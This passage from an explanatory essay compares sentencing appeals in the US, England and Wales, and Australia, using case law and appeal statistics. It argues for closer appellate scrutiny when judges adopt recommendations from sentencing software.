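In *Gall v United States* (2007), the Supreme Court considered how far a judge may go outside the range. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, but he left the drug ring and built a lawful career before prosecutors charged him. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him probation. The regional appeal court overturned the sentence because it required a stronger justification the further a judge went from the range. The Supreme Court restored probation and rejected rigid formulas based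 on the percentage difference. American appeal courts may consider the size of a departure, but they can't use it as a threshold, as an outlier test does.

*Gall* also set out two steps for appeals. The appeal court first looks for procedural errors, such as a miscalculated range, a clearly mistaken fact or a failure to explain the sentence. If it finds none, it considers whether the sentence's length is reasonable in all the circumstances, and defers substantially to the judge. The burglar whose form listed one conviction twice would have a strong argument at the first step. At the second, he would have the much harder task of showing that 27 months was unreasonable for someone with his real record.

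The guidelines changed again on 1 November 2025. According to The Federal Docket, a legal news site, the new edition eliminated "departures", which were reasons listed in the guidelines for sentencing outside the range. Judges can still do so under the general sentencing statute, but they have one fewer set of rules to misapply, so offenders have fewer procedural errors to raise on appeal.

### Excessive and lenient sentences in England and Wales

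An offender in England and Wales has 28 days to ask for permission to appeal, though the Court of Appeal can extend this. The court reduces a sentence if it is wrong in principle or "manifestly excessive", so a sentence slightly longer than the appeal judges would have chosen stands. The court can't use the offender's own appeal to make the sentence more severe overall.

Two recent decisions described in the Judicial Office's *A Review of the Year in the Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2026) show that appeal courts can correct a missed step much more easily than a debatable judgment. In *R v ANZ*, a judge had ordered an offender to pay his victim £10,000 without asking whether he could afford it. The court held that the order was unlawful because judges must consider an offender's means. In *R v Gordon*, a man with mental health difficulties had stabbed his father, and the judge added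 an order restricting his release from hospital, which none of the experts had recommended. The appeal judges said the judge should have explained why the order was necessary, but they upheld it because the decision was reasonably open to him.

Prosecutors can't appeal simply because a sentence is too short, but anyone may ask the Attorney General's Office to review certain Crown Court sentences, including those for murder, rape and robbery. The Attorney General or Solicitor General may then refer a sentence to the Court of Appeal as "unduly lenient". The law firm Burton Copeland's *Can My Sentence Be Increased?* quotes the usual test, from a 1989 case. A sentence is unduly lenient if it falls outside the range that a judge, considering all the relevant factors, could reasonably think appropriate.

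That range can be narrower than the ones statistical tests produce. In 2023, the court raised a double murderer's minimum term from 25 years to 30. A test that flags only twofold differences would have missed the original sentence. The appeal judges could treat a five-year gap as serious because they knew what he had done, which a ratio test doesn't take into account.

The time limit for challenging lenient sentences is changing. Requests have had to arrive within 28 days, which is also the Law Officers' deadline for making a referral. The government's *Victims and bereaved get more time to challenge lenient sentences* (2026) announced that victims and bereaved relatives would have up to six months if this was in the interests of justice, while everyone else would still have 28 days. The Law Officers would get up to 14 extra days for late requests. The change became law on 29 April 2026,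 according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official request page, *Ask for a Crown Court sentence to be reviewed*, still gave everyone 28 days, so the longer limit had apparently not come into force.

Because the deadlines are strict, a clerical error can also block this check. In the parliamentary debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), an opposition spokesman described a woman who lost her chance to challenge a sentence because prosecutors had sent the government the wrong date.

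### Australia's doubts about sentencing statistics

In *House v The King* (1936), the High Court of Australia described two ways to win an appeal against a sentence. The offender can identify a specific error, such as a mistaken fact, a wrong legal principle or a relevant matter that the judge ignored. The offender can also show that the sentence is unreasonable or plainly unjust, so the judge must have made an error even if nobody can find it.

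The second way resembles an outlier test, because the appeal court infers a hidden mistake from an extreme result. But the High Court has been wary of using statistics to decide what counts as extreme. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), which concerned tax fraud, it held that consistency means applying the same principles to each offender, which need not produce equal sentences. Past sentences show which range courts have used, but they don't establish that the range is correct. The court saw little use in tables and graphs of sentence lengths, because they don't show why judges chose those lengths.

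*R v Pham* (2015) concerned a heroin courier whose sentence Victoria's appeal court had shortened after comparing it with others in the state. The High Court held that courts must consider sentencing practice throughout Australia for federal offences, and it criticised the state court's statistical analysis. Chinese guidance that limits the search for similar cases to one province takes the opposite approach.

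The English Court of Appeal expressed similar doubts in a 2025 case about protesters. It said that the sentences in other cases were unlikely to help, because each case depended on its own facts. It also warned that using a three-year sentence from an earlier protest as a benchmark could push sentences up.

All of these criticisms apply to a quantile threshold, because it is based only on the length of past sentences and the few facts in the database. An Australian judge could still use a flag as a reason to read the comparable cases, but under *Hili* she couldn't treat it as proof that a recommendation was wrong.

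### What the success rates measure

The latest official figures cover different periods.

| Type of challenge | Period | Cases considered | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders' appeals, England and Wales | October 2024 to September 2025 | 722 appeals decided | 387 (54%), in the offender's favour |
| Lenient sentence references, England and Wales | 2023 | 139 referred | 93 (67%), all increased |
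| US federal appeals involving a sentence | Fiscal year 2025 | About 4,200 | 335 (8%) reversed at least partly |

The American numbers come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appeals Section*. The total of 4,200 is inferred from its percentages, and some of the reversals may concern the conviction instead of the sentence. All 335 cases went back to a lower court, and the figures don't show what sentences the offenders then received. In the wider count of federal appeals, which includes challenges to convictions, individual offenders brought 5,628 and the government brought 14.

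These percentages are shares of selected cases, so they don't measure how often judges pass the wrong sentence. The English success rate is much higher partly because a single judge first screens out weak applications. That year, single judges refused 1,660 sentence applications and let 698 go further. (The report's charts swap the captions for sentence and conviction cases, but its other totals show which is which.) The 387 successful appeals were 15% of the 2,580 sentence applications the court received, well below the 54% success rate.

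The success rate of appeals doesn't show what share of wrong sentences an appeal court corrects, because nobody has counted the errors that offenders didn't appeal. Suppose the courts in each of two countries pass 10,000 sentences a year, of which 300 are seriously wrong, and 1,000 offenders in each country appeal. In the first country, the appeal court hears every case and corrects 80 sentences, a success rate of 8%. In the second, a judge screens out 850 weak applications, and the appeal court hears the other 150 and corrects 80 sentences, a success rate of 53%. Both courts have corrected 80 of the 300 wrong sentences, or 27%.

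The standard of review also affects the success rate of appeals. A very deferential court dismisses appeals against many sentences its own judges think too long, so a low success rate may just mean the standard is hard to meet.

The two directions are hard to compare for similar reasons. English courts reduced about four times as many sentences as they increased, but this doesn't show that harsh errors are four times as common. An offender has a strong personal reason to appeal, while a lenient sentence reaches the court only if somebody complains in time, the offence is eligible and a Law Officer agrees to refer it. According to the Attorney General's Office's *Report and Business Plan 2024*, people made 1,200 requests in 2023, of which 841 were eligible and 139 led to a reference. In *Statistics at AGO*, the office describes its data on the scheme as management information, not official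 statistics.

The court agreed that 81% of the sentences referred in 2023 were unduly lenient, but increased only 67%. It can decline to increase a sentence even when it finds it unduly lenient. The Sentencing Academy's *Attorney General's References* gives the example of an offender who has made exceptional progress on a community sentence, which a prison term would interrupt. Outcomes for the 146 references made in 2024 were incomplete when the office published its report. In the first three months of 2025, the court heard 48 cases and increased 33 sentences (69%), according to the government's *Rapists and domestic abusers have sentences increased after Solicitor General intervenes* (2025).

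Some sentencing errors are found only by chance. The Judicial Office reports that appeal staff are often the first to notice that a sentence is unlawful, sometimes when the offender has appealed only against the conviction. They would not have read the file if the offender hadn't appealed.

### Why appeal courts defer

Appeal courts usually justify deference by saying that the trial judge was better placed to choose the sentence. She saw the offender, knows the details of the case and sentences people every week. In *Gall*, the Supreme Court noted that federal trial judges sentenced an average of 117 people a year. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that trial judges meet "flesh-and-blood defendants", while appeal judges read a "cold transcript".

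Michael O'Hear, an American law professor, examines these arguments in *Appellate Review of Sentences* (O'Hear, 2010) and finds most of them weak. He argues that experience improves a skill only if people learn how well they have done. Unlike a basketball player, who sees whether the ball went in, a judge rarely finds out whether a sentence was right. Appeals could provide that feedback, but deference stops them from doing so. A judge may also learn much more from the fiftieth drug case than from the hundredth. Many appeal judges have relevant experience themselves. On the court that decided *Gall* before it reached the Supreme Court, seven of the eleven active judges had been trial judges or prosecutors, and the court heard appeals in panels.

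O'Hear also doubts that seeing the offender makes a sentence better. A judge may mistake nervousness for dishonesty, or warm to someone who is good at looking sorry. Appeal judges work from the transcript, so these visual cues can't mislead them.

Another common argument is that no sentence is uniquely correct, so an appeal court has no good reason to replace one reasonable answer with another. O'Hear replies that appeal courts decide many legal questions without deference even though those questions have no single correct answer. The law on unreasonable searches, for example, began with a vague phrase that judges developed into detailed rules. Sentencing law may be vague partly because deferential appeal courts have never developed such rules for it.

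Deference also makes sentencing less fair. O'Hear imagines a judge who gives the maximum sentence to everyone caught dealing drugs in a particular neighbourhood, while her colleagues in the same courthouse consider the neighbourhood irrelevant. In effect, she applies a law of her own that no defendant could have known about. A stricter appeal court could decide whether the neighbourhood matters and require every judge to follow its decision.

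O'Hear thinks the best argument for deference is that a trial judge knows things about the local community that never enter the record. This local knowledge matters more for some crimes than others. If a fraudster's victims live in several cities, there is no obvious reason to follow the values of the city where the trial took place. O'Hear therefore proposes a sliding scale on which appeal courts would defer most when local knowledge is useful, and least when uniformity matters most and closer review would require few resources. Lee (1997), in *New "Sliding Scale of Deference" Approach to Abuse of Discretion*, had proposed a similar scale for the federal guidelines, but there the degree of deference depended on the kind of question the trial judge had decided.

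Even if O'Hear is right about competence, appeal courts have a practical reason to defer. A court that reconsidered every sentence from scratch would attract many more appeals. O'Hear acknowledges that fear of this probably explains much of the deference, although judges seldom mention it.

Some evidence from Alabama suggests that binding rules restrain severe judges better than advice does. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019) examines 221,934 sentences by 355 judges between 2002 and 2015. Alabama introduced voluntary guidelines in 2006, and offenders generally couldn't appeal if a judge ignored the guidelines. In 2013 the guidelines became presumptive for many nonviolent offences, so a judge could depart from them only by identifying an aggravating or mitigating circumstance.

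The voluntary guidelines coincided with a fall of about seven months in the average sentence, most clearly among judges of middling severity. When the guidelines became presumptive, sentences fell by almost two years, the harshest judges changed most, and differences between judges narrowed. The study can't show how much of this came from the possibility of an appeal, because the rules for judges changed too. Still, the results give courts reason to doubt that purely advisory software will have much effect on the most severe judges.

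### Deference to a system that saw only data

Most of the reasons for deferring to a trial judge don't apply to software. A program given half a dozen facts about the courier never saw him or heard his lawyer. An appeal court can claim to be in a worse position than the trial judge, but the sentencing judge is in a better position than the software because she has all the information the software had and more.

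She should therefore decide what sentence the courier deserves and treat the recommendation as one piece of evidence. If she reviewed it as an appeal court would, changing it only when it was manifestly excessive, she would approve his ten months.

The argument from experience applies partly to sentencing software. A system trained on thousands of cases draws on many more past sentences than any judge, so its recommendation can be good evidence of what courts usually do. But O'Hear's objection about feedback applies fully to the software, because its training data doesn't show which of those sentences were just.

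How well the software reflects local conditions depends on where its data come from. A system trained on recent sentences from one town may reflect that town's attitudes better than a newly arrived judge could. But a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur who defers to recommendations based on sentences passed in Borneo sets aside whatever local knowledge she has.

There is still no single correct sentence for a case. If a judge would have chosen 14 months and the software recommends 15, she has no strong reason to insist on her own number, and an appeal court shouldn't intervene whichever she picks. This is a reason to tolerate small differences from any source, but not to trust the software's figure more than hers.

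### What appeals and flags can each do

| | Appeal | Flagging and review |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The offender or, in some systems, a prosecutor or Law Officer | The software |
| Trigger | A claim that the judge made an error or that the sentence is far too long or short | A recommendation beyond the threshold |
| Timing | Often months after the sentence | Before the sentence |
| Reasons available | The judge's explanation and both sides' arguments | The form and the file, and the formula if the court has it |
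| Standard | Serious error | Distance for the flag, then the reviewer's own judgment |
| Power over the sentence | Can reduce it on the offender's appeal, but an increase usually needs a challenge from the other side | Can raise or lower it |
| Independence | Different judges in a higher court | Often the judge who will pass the sentence |
| Effect on later cases | Can set a precedent | Little, unless someone changes the software |

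A reviewer working alone may see nothing wrong in a file, but on appeal a defence lawyer has a reason to search for anything that would shorten the sentence, and the prosecution has a reason to test what the lawyer finds. The court then publishes its reasons, which can help in later cases, whereas a reviewer who corrects a flagged recommendation usually helps only one person. After *R v ANZ*, for example, any judge in England and Wales can read why it is unlawful to order compensation without asking about the offender's means.

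Precedents don't automatically reach the software, though. Suppose an appeal court rules that judges have punished an offence too severely, and the usual sentence falls from 24 months to 12. If the software averages the past five years of cases and the number of cases is steady, a year later only a fifth of its data will reflect the ruling. It will recommend:

0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 12 = 21.6 months

If a tool's data includes sentences that an appeal court has since disapproved of as too harsh, a judge who correctly follows the new ruling would look far too lenient by comparison. Designers therefore need to mark or remove those sentences.

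Flagging can reach people who never complain, because the software can screen all 10,000 recommendations, including those for offenders who have no lawyer or don't know they can appeal. The Judicial Office notes a sharp rise in applications from people who represent themselves, which has lengthened waiting times, along with a rise in lenient sentence references. The English court's target for sentence cases is five months. An offender given ten months who should have received four could serve all four before the court heard his appeal, but a flag could lead to a correction before he went to prison.

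Appeals and software flags are both weakest at catching errors near the middle of the usual range, so appeals correct few of the errors that flags miss. In the earlier example, the software flags 180 of 300 wrong recommendations and reviewers correct 90. Of the 210 errors left, 90 were flagged but approved and 120 looked ordinary and were not flagged. A deferential appeal court is much less likely to change a sentence that looks ordinary. If it corrects 10% of the flagged errors and 2% of the unflagged ones, it fixes only about 11, compared with 21 if it corrected 10% of both. The share of errors corrected by review and appeal together is then about 34%, up from 30% with review alone.

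### A mistake within the normal range

Suppose a bookkeeper pleads guilty to stealing £25,000 from her employer. People who commit similar thefts usually receive between 10 and 30 months. After a faulty update, the software gives too much weight to the value of the theft and recommends 24 months instead of 16. Because 24 months is well within the normal range, the recommendation does not trigger a flag.

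The judge would have chosen 17 months on her own, but she adopts the 24. She writes that the value of the theft and the breach of trust justify the sentence. Both facts are true and are accepted reasons for a longer sentence.

If the bookkeeper appealed, an English court would compare her 24 months with sentences of up to 30 months and probably conclude that hers was not manifestly excessive. In Australia, her lawyer couldn't point to a mistaken fact or principle in the judge's reasons, and 24 months isn't plainly unjust. An American court would find no procedural error in the explanation. If the sentence also fell within the guideline range, some American courts would presume it reasonable. Courts in all three countries would probably uphold the extra seven months.

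The outcome would be different if a clerk had typed £52,000 and the judge had relied on that number. All three systems can correct a sentence based on a clear mistake of fact, even if its length is unremarkable. A deferential appeal works reasonably well for errors that the offender can identify, but badly for a faulty formula, because every fact on the form is still correct.

Even if the bookkeeper's lawyer discovers the fault, the prosecution can reply that the judge gave her own reasons and that 24 months is a normal sentence. The appeal court might accept that the software made no difference to the sentence, as the court did in *Loomis*. Malaysia's High Court took a similarly limited approach in the Sandakan appeal.

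The appeal court is deferring to a judgment that the judge may never have made. She relied on the software and the appeal judges rely on her, so nobody with the power to sentence has decided that the bookkeeper deserves 24 months instead of 17. Once the appeal fails, lawyers can cite the decision as evidence that 24 months is acceptable for such a theft.

### Closer scrutiny of adopted recommendations

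One possible remedy is for appeal courts to defer less when a judge has adopted a recommendation. O'Hear wrote about human sentences, but his conditions for reducing deference often apply to software. Uniformity matters because the same fault may affect many offenders. Local knowledge is little reason to defer if the software has none. Review can also require little work, since the court can order the program rerun with corrected inputs or an earlier version of the formula.

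The drawbacks of closer scrutiny depend on how far it goes. Suppose an appeal court hears 100 appeals from adopted recommendations, and ten of the sentences are seriously wrong. Under ordinary deference, the court corrects two. If three appeal judges each spend two more hours on every case and decide the sentence afresh, they correct seven. That takes 600 extra hours for five more corrections, or 120 hours each. The judges may also change some of the 90 sound sentences only because they would have chosen differently. If they did this in one case out of 20, they would make four or five needless changes, though probably small ones. More offenders would also appeal once they heard that their chances had improved.

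Judges might also try to avoid the scrutiny. If it applied only to sentences that matched the recommendation, the bookkeeper's judge could avoid it by imposing 23 months instead of 24. Chinese judges can similarly avoid a deviation alert by moving towards the software's figure. Widening the rule to sentences within, say, three months of the recommendation would cover more of these evasions, but also sentences from judges who reached a similar number independently.

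A better trigger is the absence of evidence that the judge made her own decision. The appeal court could ask whether she recorded a provisional sentence before seeing the recommendation, whether she gave reasons specific to the case, and whether the defence had access to the form. If so, the usual deference is justified, because she made the decision herself, as deference assumes. If not, the appeal court could send the case to another judge, who would sentence the offender without seeing the recommendation or the original sentence. This avoids asking three appeal judges to choose a new sentence after seeing the original.

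This rule would have helped the bookkeeper. If her judge had written down a provisional sentence of 17 months and then imposed 24, the appeal court would have wanted to know what changed the judge's mind. If the judge had written nothing down, the bookkeeper would have received a new hearing. The rule would be less useful if judges could see the recommendation before writing a provisional sentence to match it.

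A new hearing wastes money if the original sentence turns out to be right. Courts can avoid most of that expense by having judges spend a few minutes recording their own view before they see the software's recommendation. If the software can't hide its recommendation or the maker won't disclose the inputs, many more cases would need a new hearing, and the court should count those hearings as a cost of using the software.
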